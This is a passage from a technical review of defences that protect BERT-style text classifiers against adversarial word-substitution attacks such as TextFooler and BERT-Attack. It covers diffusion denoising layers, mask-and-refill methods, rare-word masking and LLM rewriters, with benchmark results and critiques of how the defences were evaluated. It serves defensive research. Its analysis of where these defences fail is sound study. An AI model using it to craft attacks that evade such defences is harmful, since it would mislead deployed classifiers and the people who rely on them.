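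Two details change the size of the mismatch but don't remove it. First, the update formula adds fresh noise after every subtraction, with a standard deviation of 0.053 at step 5, so later passes receive inputs closer to those in training. Second, the noise schedule may rise more slowly than the table assumes. It comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel's 2020 image model, which spread the same rise over 1,000 steps. If DiffuseDef uses the first 30 of those steps, the layer's training noise at step 5 was about 0.026. On IMDB, with a maximum of 10 steps, the gap is wider, at 0.01 against 0.15.

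### Why should the layer remove an attack it has never seen?

The usual argument comes from research on images. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. DiffPure adds noise to an attacked image and then removes it with a diffusion model. They proved that the distributions of attacked and clean images can only become more alike as noise is added. Enough noise drowns out any kind of attack, and the diffusion model reconstructs an image from what is left.

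Too much noise also wipes out the content that determines the label. Nie and colleagues express this with a bound on the distance between the clean image x and the purified image x̂, which holds with high probability:

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖ε_a‖ + √(e^{2γ} − 1)·C_δ + γ·C_s

Here ε_a is the attacker's change, γ grows with the amount of noise, and the two C's are constants. The last two terms grow with the noise, which is the argument for keeping the noise small. But the right-hand side is never smaller than ‖ε_a‖, the distance before purification. So the bound limits the damage purification can do but doesn't guarantee that the purified image will be any closer to the clean one.

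The DiffPure argument fits DiffuseDef poorly. Noise can hide an attack only if the two are similar in size. DiffuseDef's noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in any direction, including the one in which the attack moved the hidden state, whereas Li and colleagues measured an average distance of 12.5 between the clean and adversarial hidden states of their FreeLB++ model.

A better reason is that the training loss, the average squared error, is smallest when the layer predicts the average of all the noise vectors that could have produced h_t, weighted by how likely each one is. Subtracting that estimate in full would give the average of all the clean states that could have produced h_t. An ideal diffusion layer therefore moves any input towards plausible clean states, whether noise or an attacker displaced it.

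How strongly the layer pulls a hidden state towards the clean average depends on the direction. Suppose clean states follow a bell curve along some direction with a standard deviation of s, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.086. The best estimate of the clean state then keeps a fraction s²/(s² + 0.086²) of any deviation from the average. This is 99% where clean texts vary a lot (s = 1) and 5% where they hardly vary (s = 0.02). The layer would therefore remove most of an attack that pushes a sports story in a direction where clean texts hardly vary, but a push towards world news would survive, because clean texts also differ in that direction. Projection with TMD has the same limitation.

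Measurements on images partly support this account. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) attacked small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and purified them with a DiffPure-style method. The attacked photographs were at an average distance of 1.08 from the originals, and the purified ones were at 3.64. A structural measure of visual similarity also got worse. Purification therefore does not protect the classifier by recovering the clean image.

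Liu and Wei traced the protection mainly to randomness and, to a lesser extent, to compression. Under a white-box attack, the classifier with purification was right on 71.9% of images, but accuracy fell to 23.7% when the attack could be tuned to the exact random numbers that purification would use. With the random numbers held fixed, purification shrank a cloud of slightly altered versions of one image to about a quarter of its radius, so fewer of them crossed a decision boundary. It mostly compressed movements off the manifold and largely preserved movements along it, as expected from the calculation above.

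Compression also needed a lot of noise. With fixed random numbers, accuracy under attack was 0.1% when purification used 10 noise steps and 35.3% when it used 150. DiffuseDef adds noise for only one step. Image and text attacks differ too much for these percentages to apply to text, but the results still cast doubt on the idea that adding and removing a little noise is what protects a text classifier.

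### How much DiffuseDef adds to adversarial training

Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset under the limits of the 2021 benchmark and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives their results for BERT with ordinary fine-tuning, with FreeLB++, and with DiffuseDef on top of FreeLB++.

| Dataset and test | Plain BERT | FreeLB++ | FreeLB++ with DiffuseDef |
|---|---|---|---|
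| AG News, clean | 94.4% | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 10.2% | 54.7% | 84.5% |
| IMDB, clean | 93.3% | 94.3% | 94.4% |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 7.7% | 44.2% | 82.1% |
| QNLI, clean | 90.8% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| QNLI, TextFooler | 21.5% | 45.6% | 66.7% |

DiffuseDef raises an adversarially trained model's accuracy under attack by 21 to 38 percentage points and barely changes its clean accuracy. Under BERT-Attack, the gains over FreeLB++ are larger on all three datasets, with accuracy rising from 44.6% to 84.6% on AG News, from 40.6% to 84.0% on IMDB and from 30.5% to 64.4% on QNLI. On AG News and IMDB, which only require identifying a news topic or a film review's sentiment, accuracy under attack comes within about 12 points of clean accuracy.

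Results are worse on QNLI, with a gap of nearly 24 points under TextFooler, perhaps because whether a sentence answers a question often depends on one word. The clean states for "yes" and "no" therefore probably lie close together, so a denoiser that moves a state towards its clean neighbours is more likely to move it towards the wrong ones.

The diffusion layer also improves defences other than FreeLB++ and models other than BERT. When Li and colleagues built DiffuseDef on RSMI, a defence that trains with random noise and masks words at inference, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 52.6% to 82.7% on AG News, from 60.0% to 80.9% on IMDB and from 35.2% to 55.5% on QNLI. With RoBERTa and FreeLB++, DiffuseDef reached 85.6%, 86.2% and 64.6% on the same datasets. Adding the diffusion layer also improved a classifier trained on texts generated in advance with TextFooler.

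DiffuseDef also resists attacks on long texts better than FreeLB++ alone. A long review gives the attacker more words to try, and FreeLB++ alone resisted almost no attacks on reviews of more than 300 tokens. With the diffusion layer, resistance still declined with length, but much more slowly.

The diffusion layer protects against attacks it was not trained on. The most informative evidence comes from a version without adversarial training, where Gaussian noise was the only perturbation used to train any part of the system. On AG News, this version classified 80.3% of texts correctly under TextFooler, 80.9% under TextBugger and 80.5% under BERT-Attack, compared with 10.2%, 25.4% and 27.1% for plain BERT.

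The three figures are also surprisingly similar, although the attacks get their substitutes in different ways. The attacks all search for important words, and Li and colleagues found that very high importance scores become rarer with DiffuseDef, so the layer may protect texts mainly by disrupting this search. If it instead worked by removing the particular distortion that each attack leaves in the hidden state, it would probably do better against some attacks than others.

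### Why denoising and averaging work so much better together

Li and colleagues switched off one component at a time on AG News. Set beside FreeLB++ alone, their results show that neither averaging nor denoising achieves much without the other:

| Version | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB++ alone | 54.7% | 56.5% | 44.6% |
| Average of ten noisy copies, no denoising | 57.1% | 58.4% | 47.7% |
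| One denoised copy, no averaging | 64.2% | 65.8% | 54.9% |
| Average of ten denoised copies | 84.5% | 86.0% | 84.6% |

Under TextFooler, averaging alone adds 2.4 percentage points and denoising alone adds 9.5, but together they add 29.8. Under BERT-Attack, the combination adds 40 points, about three times the sum of the separate gains.

Averaging does so little without denoising because the copies differ from h only by noise of about 0.01 per dimension, which averaging ten of them cuts to about 0.003. The classifier head therefore receives practically the same hidden state as it would without the defence, including all of the attacker's changes. Ensembling methods that mask or replace words don't have this problem, because each copy goes through the encoder with different words and produces a substantially different hidden state.

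The role of averaging is less clear than that of denoising, but it may help by making the outputs less random. The attacker calls the model hundreds of times and succeeds as soon as one call returns a wrong label, so even rare random errors matter. If random fluctuation gave a text the wrong label in 0.2% of calls (an invented figure), the chance of at least one wrong label over 400 calls would be 1 − 0.998⁴⁰⁰, or about 55%. Denoising makes the outputs more random because each update adds fresh noise, and averaging ten copies cuts the standard deviation of that randomness by a factor of about three. If this explanation is right, denoising provides the protection, and averaging makes the attacker less likely to succeed by chance.

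Averaging strengthens the defence considerably, even though it makes the outputs steadier. This suggests that random outputs do more than confuse the attacker. If confusion were their main effect, averaging should weaken the defence.

The effect of extra denoising steps is harder to explain. With a single copy, accuracy under TextFooler rose from about 58% with one step to 64.2% with the usual five, and then only to about 65% with thirty. With ten copies, the number of steps made hardly any difference. Li and colleagues suspect that the version that averages ten copies has reached a ceiling in accuracy.

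The published formulas do not easily account for this. With only one denoising step, every quantity in the update is around 0.01 per dimension: the noise added at the start, the fraction of the estimate that DiffuseDef subtracts, and the fresh noise added at the end. A single copy and the average of ten should then be nearly identical, yet accuracy is 58% with a single copy and roughly 84% with the average. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, because noise this small would change the classification only of texts that sit almost exactly on the boundary. Either the software adds more noise than the formulas imply, or the layer's estimates are far larger, and vary far more between copies, than the noise it was trained on. Measuring how far each copy moves at each step would show which explanation is right. Until somebody does this, the ablation is good evidence that the combination works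 but much weaker evidence about why.

### What it costs to run

DiffuseDef needs less computation than the older ensembling methods. Running ten copies through five denoising steps takes 50 passes through a single layer, whereas running ten copies through BERT's encoder takes 120 layer passes. For a text of 256 tokens, Li and colleagues put the total at 267 billion arithmetic operations, against 459 billion for the older methods. With one denoising step, the total is 96 billion, about twice that of plain BERT, and the results with ten copies suggest that this setting performs almost as well.

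Training the diffusion layer on one graphics card took six hours for AG News, four for IMDB and three for QNLI, about as long as ordinary fine-tuning. The full system also includes adversarial training of the base model, which takes many times longer than fine-tuning. On AG News this adds only four or five percentage points of accuracy under attack, so a defender with limited computing resources could reasonably leave it out.

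### Adding noise to the label instead

Diffusion defences for text are still rare. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, selected fifty papers on diffusion models in attacks and defences, and only three describe defences for text classifiers.

An earlier design, *ROIC-DM* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), runs the diffusion process over the label rather than the hidden state. It represents the label as a vector with a 1 for the correct category and a 0 for each of the others, so Sports among four topics might be (0, 1, 0, 0). Training adds noise to this vector in up to 1,000 steps, using the same formula as DiffuseDef, and a network learns to estimate the noise from the noisy label, the step number and BERT's encoding of the text.

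To classify a new text, ROIC-DM starts from a label vector of pure noise and denoises it 1,000 times. The largest number in the final vector gives the category. After 1,000 steps of adding noise, less than 1% of the original label remains, so the starting vector carries practically no information about the category. That information has to come from the text.

Yuan and colleagues also add advice from an ordinary fine-tuned BERT, whose predicted probabilities they feed in at every step. On AG News they report the following:

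| Model | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 94.0% | 20.5% | 14.6% |
| ROIC-DM without advice | 91.8% | 60.3% | 46.4% |
| ROIC-DM with advice from BERT | 95.1% | 78.7% | 49.0% |

With the full method, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 13.9% to 55.4% on SST-2 and from 6.4% to 53.3% on MRPC. Yuan and colleagues attacked 500 texts per dataset with different software, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those for DiffuseDef.

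It is not clear why this should work. The method denoises the label, while the attacked text's encoding enters the calculation unchanged at every step. Yuan and colleagues argue that training pairs each text with many noisy labels and so covers a larger space of inputs. But this adds variety only to the labels, not to the text that the attacker changes. The random starting point makes the method's confidence scores fluctuate, which may hinder the attacker's search, but the experiments do not separate this effect from the method's other effects.

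BERT's advice raises ROIC-DM's accuracy under TextFooler by 18 points, even though TextFooler succeeds on 79% of its attempts against BERT alone. This may be because an attacker has to mislead two encoders with the same substitutions, but that would not explain why the advice adds less than three points under BERT-Attack.

### Denoisers for the hidden states of larger models

DiffuseDef's layer learned from the hidden states of small classifiers. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained much larger denoisers on generative language models. Their Generative Latent Prior, or GLP, learned from one billion hidden states taken from the middle layer of Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters as these processed web pages. The training method is a close relative of DiffuseDef's. It mixes a clean state h with noise in proportions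 set by t, which runs from 0 to 1:

h_t = (1 − t)·h + t·ε

A network then learns to estimate ε − h, the vector from the clean state h to the noise ε. Denoising moves the state in the opposite direction in small steps.

Luo and colleagues used GLP mainly to repair hidden states that a researcher has altered on purpose. In steering, the researcher adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden states to push its output towards, for example, positive sentiment. A strong push often makes the text incoherent. In one example, a model steered towards scientific testing kept repeating the same phrase. GLP rescales the steered state to a standard size, mixes it with an equal amount of noise, and denoises the mixture in 20 steps. With this repair, the model in the example produced a grammatical sentence about official testing methods.

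That is far more noise than DiffuseDef uses, yet it does little harm to unaltered hidden states. When Luo and colleagues noised and denoised every ordinary token's state in the 8-billion-parameter model, the model's prediction loss rose by only 0.05. It rose by 0.20 with a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each state from a small number of learned features. The same denoiser also worked on the version of Llama trained to follow instructions, raising its loss by 0.09. These results suggest that, with a good enough denoiser, a defence could add enough noise to disrupt an attack without destroying the information the model needs from a clean text.

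The steering results are less encouraging. Luo and colleagues tested GLP on 500 steering directions from a sparse autoencoder, on three personality traits, including evil, and on positive sentiment. In each case GLP allowed stronger steering at the same level of fluency. It removed the side effects of the added vector and kept its meaning, as its designers intended. But when an attacker has shifted the hidden state of a sports story towards world news, a defender wants the change in meaning removed. A denoiser that treats the shift as content will preserve it and may even make the state look more like that of an ordinary world news story.

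None of these tests used adversarial text, so how well GLP would work as a defence is unknown. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high denoising error could flag unusual hidden states, which would make GLP a detector. They also found that each 60-fold increase in computing power halved the gap between the training loss and its estimated floor, and that steering improved as the loss fell.

*UniSteer* (2026) trains a similar model that also takes a written description as input, so one denoiser can steer towards many behaviours. The denoiser can also classify a hidden state by comparing how well the state fits different descriptions. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) applies GLP to models that process protein sequences. It tests how closely generated hidden states resemble real ones and how well single units inside the denoiser identify biological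 concepts. It again finds that the loss depends on the total amount of computing.

GLP would be difficult to adapt to defend a classifier because it is large and denoises each token's vector separately. Its biggest denoiser for the 1-billion-parameter Llama has 3.3 billion parameters, while DiffuseDef's layer is about a tenth the size of BERT. DiffuseDef's transformer layer also processes all the tokens together, so it can use the rest of the sentence to correct the vector of a swapped word.

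## How do masked language models restore attacked words?

TMD and DiffuseDef correct vectors after the encoder computes them. A defender can instead repair the words before encoding, and masked language models suit this job because they are trained to predict hidden words. The basic method, mask-and-refill, hides some words, has the model fill them in, and gives the resulting text to the classifier. Most versions hide words at random because the defender doesn't know which ones the attacker changed.

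### One headline, two outcomes

The attacked headline from the earlier example reads "Attacker apologises to United supporters after angry outburst". The attack replaced "striker" with "attacker" and "fans" with "supporters", and the classifier now labels the headline World with a confidence of 0.52. Suppose the denoiser hides two of the eight words. The table shows two possible draws of hidden words, with invented refills and scores.

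| What the model sees | After refilling | Label |
|---|---|---|
| ____ apologises to United supporters after ____ outburst | Manager apologises to United supporters after furious outburst | Sports (0.88) |
| Attacker ____ to ____ supporters after angry outburst | Attacker surrenders to rebel supporters after angry outburst | World (0.93) |

When "attacker" is hidden, the remaining words suggest football, so the model fills the gap with a football word. This restores the correct label, but the headline now reports a manager's apology instead of a striker's. If "attacker" stays visible while other words are hidden, the model fills those gaps with words that suit a violent attacker, which moves the headline further from sport than it was before the repair.

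The bad draw is more likely, since "attacker" stays visible three times out of four. Even at a masking rate of 30%, the chance of masking both attack words in the same copy is only about 9%, and it falls with every further word the attacker changes. A denoiser of this kind therefore needs a way to handle attack words that stay unmasked.

### Correcting words that are still visible

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *RMLM*, trained a BERT model to correct visible words as well as fill gaps. Their method starts by corrupting about 25% of the tokens in every incoming text (15% on SST-2). Each chosen token meets one of five fates:

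| Treatment | Share of chosen tokens |
|---|---|
| Replace with a random synonym | 50% |
| Replace with the mask marker | 20% |
| Replace with BERT's marker for unknown words | 10% |
| Replace with a random token | 10% |
| Leave unchanged | 10% |

The synonyms come from a table with up to 32 entries per word, drawn from WordNet without much quality control. The entry for "glad" contains "delighted" and "grateful", but also "king" and "sword". Wang and colleagues suspect that this noise may even help.

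They then fine-tune the repair model, which they call the BERT defender, on the clean training texts. It receives a corrupted text x′ and learns to predict the original words w by minimising

L = −Σ log p(w_i | x′), summed over the corrupted positions i

An ordinary masked language model learns mostly to fill in masked words, but a swapped synonym is not masked. Half of the corruptions here are synonyms, so the repair model also has to learn when a visible word does not belong. It needs this ability because the random corruption changes any given attack word only 22.5% of the time. At inference the model predicts a word for every position, so it can still replace an attack word such as "attacker" when the corruption missed it.

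RMLM samples each word from the model's predictions instead of taking the likeliest one. It adds a random number g to the raw score h of every word in the vocabulary and picks the word with the highest total:

chosen word = the k that maximises h_k + g_k, where g_k = −log(−log U_k)

Each U is a random number between 0 and 1. With this particular kind of noise, the method picks every word exactly as often as its softmax probability says it should. Suppose only three words are plausible at the start of the headline:

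| Word | Raw score h | Probability | Noise g | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| manager | 2.0 | 51% | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| striker | 1.6 | 34% | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| attacker | 0.8 | 15% | 0.3 | 1.1 |

This time RMLM replaces "attacker" with "striker". On another call it might choose "manager" or leave the word unchanged, so an adversary who sends the same text twice can get different scores.

Finally, Wang and colleagues train the classifier and the repair model together, because repaired texts differ from the texts the classifier was originally trained on. Picking a single word would block the gradient, since a small change in the scores usually doesn't change which word is picked. During training, RMLM therefore passes the classifier a blend of the candidate words, weighted by the softmax of their totals. In the example, the blend is 52% "striker", 32% "manager" and 16% "attacker". The classifier's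 error can then adjust the repair model, and the classifier trains on a new variant of each text on every pass.

At inference, RMLM samples two repaired versions of the text, classifies both, and returns the more confident result, though a built-in detector may reject the text if the two labels differ. With a BERT classifier, this takes three passes through a BERT-sized network. The table gives accuracy under attack for BERT alone and then with RMLM.

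| Dataset | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 39.0% → 81.0% | 45.1% → 72.4% | 38.8% → 48.1% |
| IMDB | 1.8% → 54.7% | 6.7% → 47.6% | 0.7% → 32.5% |
| SST-2 | 21.8% → 52.6% | 23.0% → 34.9% | 16.1% → 18.5% |

Clean accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points on AG News and IMDB, but by more on the short texts of SST-2. The method also works in front of quite different classifiers. With an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, it raised accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 44.5% to 81.2%, about the same as with BERT.

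### How much of this comes from the repair?

The repair model contributes less than the design suggests. Wang and colleagues also tested the components with an IMDB classifier that had never trained on repaired texts. Under PWWS, random corruption without repair raised accuracy from 6.7% to 22.5%, and adding the repair model lowered it to 16.3%. Adding the repair model also lowered accuracy under BERT-Attack, from 6.2% to 2.9%. It helped only under TextFooler, where accuracy rose from 30.0% to 39.7%. The repair therefore seems to help mainly when the classifier has been trained on its output.

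The detector also contributes to the defence. Without it, RMLM still reached 77.0% on AG News under TextFooler, but only 27.2% under BERT-Attack, which is worse than no defence. One possible reason is that BERT-Attack takes its substitutes from a BERT model, so the BERT model that repairs them already assigns them a high probability.

Corrupting the training text with synonyms improves accuracy under attack. When Wang and colleagues retrained the whole system with ordinary masking instead, accuracy on IMDB dropped from 47.6% to 29.7% under PWWS, from 32.5% to 15.5% under BERT-Attack, and from 54.7% to 48.5% under TextFooler. The defence and PWWS both use WordNet, but this overlap probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because accuracy dropped almost as much under BERT-Attack, which doesn't use WordNet.

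RMLM scored well below its headline figure of 81.0% in another laboratory's tests. For the DiffuseDef paper, Li and colleagues tested it under the 2021 benchmark's limits and measured 45.6% on AG News and 48.8% on IMDB under TextFooler. Wang and colleagues' attack was probably weaker, even though they put no limit on queries or changed words. Plain BERT kept an accuracy of 39.0% on AG News in their test but only 10.2% in the DiffuseDef test, and their TextFooler queried plain BERT 151 times per text, compared with 348 in the DiffuseDef test. The two groups used different attack software with different default settings. In the DiffuseDef test, RMLM also did better under BERT-Attack (54.1%) than under TextFooler, which is evidence against the idea that BERT's own substitutes are especially hard for RMLM to repair.

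### Repairing many copies at once

RMLM corrupts a text once and relies on a specially trained repair model. Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, rely on numbers instead. They make ten copies of the text, mask different random words in each, and insert extra masks between the words. A masked language model fills all the gaps, the classifier processes every copy, and the defence averages the probabilities:

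p(label) = (1/N)·Σ p(label | refilled copy i), with N = 10

The same BERT does the refilling and the classifying. Li and colleagues train it on both tasks and add adversarial training.

On IMDB, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 20.4% to 81.5% when the attacker could try 12 candidates per word, and from 2.8% to 51.0% with 50 candidates. The gains on AG News were smaller, from 32.8% to 61.5% with 12 candidates and from 19.4% to 34.9% with 50. Clean accuracy fell by a little over one point on both datasets. The similarity thresholds, 0.7 on IMDB and 0.5 on AG News, were looser than the 2021 benchmark's 0.84, so some of the attacked texts probably drifted far from the originals.

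Repairing several copies of a text works much better than repairing one. With a separate, untrained mask-filler on 100 reviews, one refilled copy raised accuracy under TextFooler only from 10% to 20% and cut clean accuracy from 94% to 87%. Ten copies raised accuracy under attack to 72% and returned clean accuracy to 94%. Using more than ten brought no further improvement. A single refill often introduces mistakes, but these tend to differ from copy to copy, so averaging removes many of them.

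Li and colleagues also print some of the refilled texts, which show how little the model restores. In a favourable review, TextFooler had changed "common" to "general", "forever" to "endless", "suburbs" to "city" and "avid" to "amateur", among other words. Of the four refilled copies, one recovers both "common" and "forever", and the other three recover none of the four words. The copies also add new oddities, such as "skateboards" where the original had "powerboards". Yet the classifier gave all four the correct label, with confidence between 76% and 81%. The averaging defence can evidently work without recovering the original words if the text's overall sentiment is still clear, and a long review has plenty of other evidence for that.

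### Averaging the scores or counting votes

In *MaskPure*, Gietz and Kalita (2024) changed this design by fine-tuning a separate mask-filler on each dataset, without altering the classifier, and by testing different ways to combine the results. MaskPure masks 30% of the tokens at random in each of 11 copies of the input and needs no adversarial training.

Their example of combining has five copies and two labels. The copies give the first label confidences of 0.90, 0.76, 1.00, 0.81 and 0.16, so four of the five vote for it. The defence can report the average confidence (0.73), the share of votes (0.80), or simply 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. All three choose the same label here, but they tell an attacker different amounts. On AG News the choice had a large effect:

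| Attack | Plain BERT | Average | Share of votes | Winner only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, 12 candidates | 29.5% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 85.8% |
| TextFooler, 50 candidates | 16.5% | 53.5% | 69.3% | 84.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 37.1% | 68.9% | 79.2% | 87.8% |

DeepWordBug is an attack that misspells words by swapping, deleting or changing letters.

In the last two columns, the defence repairs the text and chooses the label by vote in the same way. The only difference is whether the attacker can see how close the vote was. Hiding the margin adds almost 15 points under TextFooler with 50 candidates. This gain doesn't come from restoring words, and a service that already returns only a label would get much of it without any repair.

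With plain averaging, which is the fairer comparison, MaskPure does not clearly beat the earlier method. On AG News it scores 63.9% against 61.5% with 12 candidates, and 53.5% against 34.9% with 50. On IMDB, with 12 candidates, it scores 73.0% against 81.5%, although Gietz and Kalita tested only 100 reviews, which leaves a sampling error of more than four points. They suggest that training one model for two tasks makes it worse at both. In Li and colleagues' experiments, however, the shared model did better as the mask-filler than an ordinary BERT (45% against 20% with a single copy). But that BERT had not been fine-tuned on film reviews, so nobody has yet directly compared a shared model with a well-tuned separate one.

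### Masking the influential words

Random masking misses most attack words. Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, aim the masks instead. Their method, RSMI, classifies the text once, treats the predicted label ŷ as if it were correct, and measures how strongly the loss L would respond to a small change in each word's vector x_t:

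influence of word t = ‖∇L(x, ŷ)‖, with the gradient taken with respect to x_t

RSMI then masks two to four of the most influential words. Attackers look for influential words too, so the words they changed should rank high. RSMI also adds Gaussian noise to the output of three or four of the encoder's layers, during both training and use, and the classifier learns to work with it. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4, at least twenty times what DiffuseDef adds.

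RSMI never refills the gaps. Moon and colleagues argue that it doesn't have to, because the probability of a label y given a masked text m is already an average over all the words that could fill the gap:

p(y | m) = Σ p(w | m)·p(y | m, w), summed over the possible words w

Suppose the gap in front of "apologises to United supporters" could be filled by "manager" (40%), "striker" (30%) or "minister" (30%), and the classifier's confidence that the completed headline is Sports would be 0.88, 0.91 or 0.35 respectively. Its confidence for the masked headline should then be 0.4 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.35 ≈ 0.73. Mask-and-refill estimates this average by trying a few words. A classifier trained on masked texts might learn to produce it in one step, but the formula describes an ideal classifier, and nothing guarantees that BERT behaves like one.

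RSMI first makes five noisy predictions. If they disagree too much, it makes 50 copies of the text, each with a different selection of influential words masked. For the main tests, Moon and colleagues averaged the copies' scores instead of counting votes, because hiding the scores "can give a false impression" of robustness. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 16.8% to 63.2% on AG News and from 5.9% to 56.4% on IMDB. Voting would have given 85.4% and 77.2%, a jump similar to the one in MaskPure.

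Masking helps far more on long texts. With the noise layers but no masks at inference, RSMI reached 60.4% on AG News and 34.9% on IMDB, so the masks added about 3 points for news items and more than 21 for the longer reviews. They also make inference take about 3.5 times as long as with an ordinary classifier.

Moon and colleagues compared masking random words with masking the most influential ones, using a version without noise layers. When five random words were masked, attacks succeeded 68% of the time against a single masked copy but 96% of the time against an average of 50 copies. When the five most influential words were masked, with no randomness to confuse the attacker, attacks succeeded 81% of the time. Random masks thus protected the classifier mostly by making its scores erratic, and averaging removed that protection.

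This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that ten copies did much better than one. Both results could hold if averaging gives the attacker steadier scores to search with but also removes the defence's own random errors, as it may in DiffuseDef. Refilled copies contain many such errors, as the drop in clean accuracy to 87% shows, so the benefit of averaging them could easily outweigh the harm. A classifier trained on masked texts probably makes fewer random errors, so averaging would help it less.

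In their original papers, RMLM scores 81.0% on AG News under TextFooler and RSMI scores 63.2%. But when DiffuseDef tested both against the same attack, RSMI led by 7 points on AG News and 11 on IMDB.

### One masked copy, no refilling

*Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Computational Linguistics*) presents the most recent and simplest of these designs, which drops the refilling, the noise and the averaging. The method, DDM, fine-tunes BERT on texts with extra masks inserted at the beginning, equal in number to 20% of the text's tokens. This trains the classifier to handle masks without removing any words from the text. At inference, DDM masks the 20% of tokens that occur least often in the training data and classifies the result once.

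Rarity is a useful clue because attackers often have to replace a common word with a less common synonym. On AG News, TextFooler changed nearly eight tokens per text, and DDM masked 92% of the changed tokens and 5% of the untouched ones. Random masking at 30% would hide all eight changed tokens in about one copy out of 15,000. On the shorter sentences of SST-2, DDM masked only 69% of the changed tokens. It could also fail on the headline about the striker, since "attacker" and "supporters" are common in news stories, and "apologises" and "outburst" may well be rarer.

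DDM raised accuracy under TextFooler attacks from 19.1% to 82.3% on AG News, from 10.3% to 76.3% on IMDB and from 4.6% to 63.3% on SST-2, without reducing accuracy on clean text. It also takes little computing time. Classifying the AG News test texts took 2.8 seconds with or without DDM, plus 1.1 seconds to rank the tokens.

The difficulty of this test is uncertain. Yang and colleagues describe the test set as 1,000 texts that had already been attacked successfully, but they don't make clear whether the attacker searched again with DDM in place. If the attack only replayed texts that had fooled plain BERT, the results are weak evidence of how DDM would perform against an attacker who can query the defended model. Yang and colleagues also copied most of the competing results from the original papers, so DDM's 1.3-point lead over RMLM on AG News is not good evidence that DDM works better.

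Their comparison of masking with refilling is more informative, since both versions ran in the same set-up. In each case the denoiser masked the rarest words, and then either left the gaps or had a masked language model fill them. These are the accuracies under TextFooler, where MR is another set of short film reviews:

| Dataset | Trained with masks, gaps left | Trained with masks, gaps refilled | Ordinary classifier, gaps left | Ordinary classifier, gaps refilled |
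|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 82.3% | 71.0% | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| IMDB | 76.3% | 69.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% |
| SST-2 | 63.3% | 52.9% | 41.7% | 40.2% |
| MR | 55.2% | 53.2% | 37.8% | 47.3% |

For a classifier trained with masks, leaving the gaps worked better than refilling them on all four datasets, including under the three other attacks tested. A wrong refill gives the classifier false evidence, which a gap does not. For an ordinary classifier, refilling helped a lot on AG News under every attack but made no consistent difference on the other datasets. Refilling therefore makes most sense when the defender can't retrain the classifier, as MaskPure assumes.

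DDM depends little on the mask marker itself. When Yang and colleagues replaced it with the marker BERT normally uses to pad short texts, accuracy on AG News under TextFooler was 85.7%. With the marker for unknown words, it was 78.9%. BERT never learned to predict anything from the padding marker, so DDM probably works by removing suspicious words rather than by having the network predict the missing ones.

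Yang and colleagues offer a geometric argument for removing them. They treat the unchanged part of the sentence as the origin, and write a for the vector of the original word and b for the vector of whatever now stands in its place. They then assume that the text's final vector is equally likely to lie anywhere on the line between the origin and the word's vector. The expected squared distance between the final vectors of the original text and the altered one is

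⅓‖a‖² + ⅓‖b‖² − ½ a·b

Suppose a has length 1. A substitute of the same length that points the opposite way gives a distance of 1.17, while a mask with a vector of length 0.2 at right angles to a gives 0.35, so masking is clearly better. But if b points the same way as a, because the substitute is a faithful synonym or because nobody attacked the word, the distance is only 0.17, and masking roughly doubles it to 0.35. The assumption of equal likelihood is crude, but the calculation captures the trade-off and is consistent with the experiments. DDM worked best when it masked about 15% to 30% of a text, and accuracy declined beyond that as more of the content disappeared.

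The hard part is deciding which words to mask, and better choices improve accuracy. With a detector that uses a masked language model to find suspicious words, DDM's accuracy on AG News under TextFooler rose from 82.3% to 88.7%. Yang and colleagues also had two larger models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and GPT-3.5, find and mask suspicious words before classifying the text. On samples of 100 attacked news items, this raised Llama 3's accuracy under TextFooler from 69.4% to 86.7% and GPT-3.5's from 70.9% to 89.9%.

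## Can a large language model clean the text before it is classified?

A masked language model repairs a text gap by gap, and most of the words around each gap stay as the attacker left them. A generative model can instead rewrite the whole text. The defender passes every incoming text through this model, the rewriter, and gives its output to the classifier, which needs no changes.

### A rewriter trained on the attacker's steps

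Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, built a rewriter called ATINTER from T5, a Google model that turns one text into another. They used the version with 220 million parameters. To get training examples, they ran TextFooler on every text in the training set and kept the intermediate versions as well as the finished adversarial texts. The rewriter learns to turn each of these back into the clean text. It also trains on clean texts paired with themselves, so that it learns to leave them alone. For the headline about the striker, the training pairs would be:

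| Input | Target output |
|---|---|
| Attacker apologises to United fans after angry outburst | Striker apologises to United fans after angry outburst |
| Attacker apologises to United supporters after angry outburst | Striker apologises to United fans after angry outburst |
| Striker apologises to United fans after angry outburst | Striker apologises to United fans after angry outburst |

The first input lowers the classifier's confidence in Sports but does not yet fool it. An attacker who queries the defended system will send many such half-finished texts, so it helps if the rewriter can repair them too.

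Gupta and colleagues report the share of attacks that fail, with no limit on queries. These are their results for TextFooler against BERT, where MNLI asks how two sentences are logically related:

| Dataset | Average length | BERT alone | BERT with ATINTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 44 words | 18.2% | 73.0% |
| MNLI | 34 words | 1.1% | 16.1% |
| MR | 22 words | 10.7% | 21.1% |
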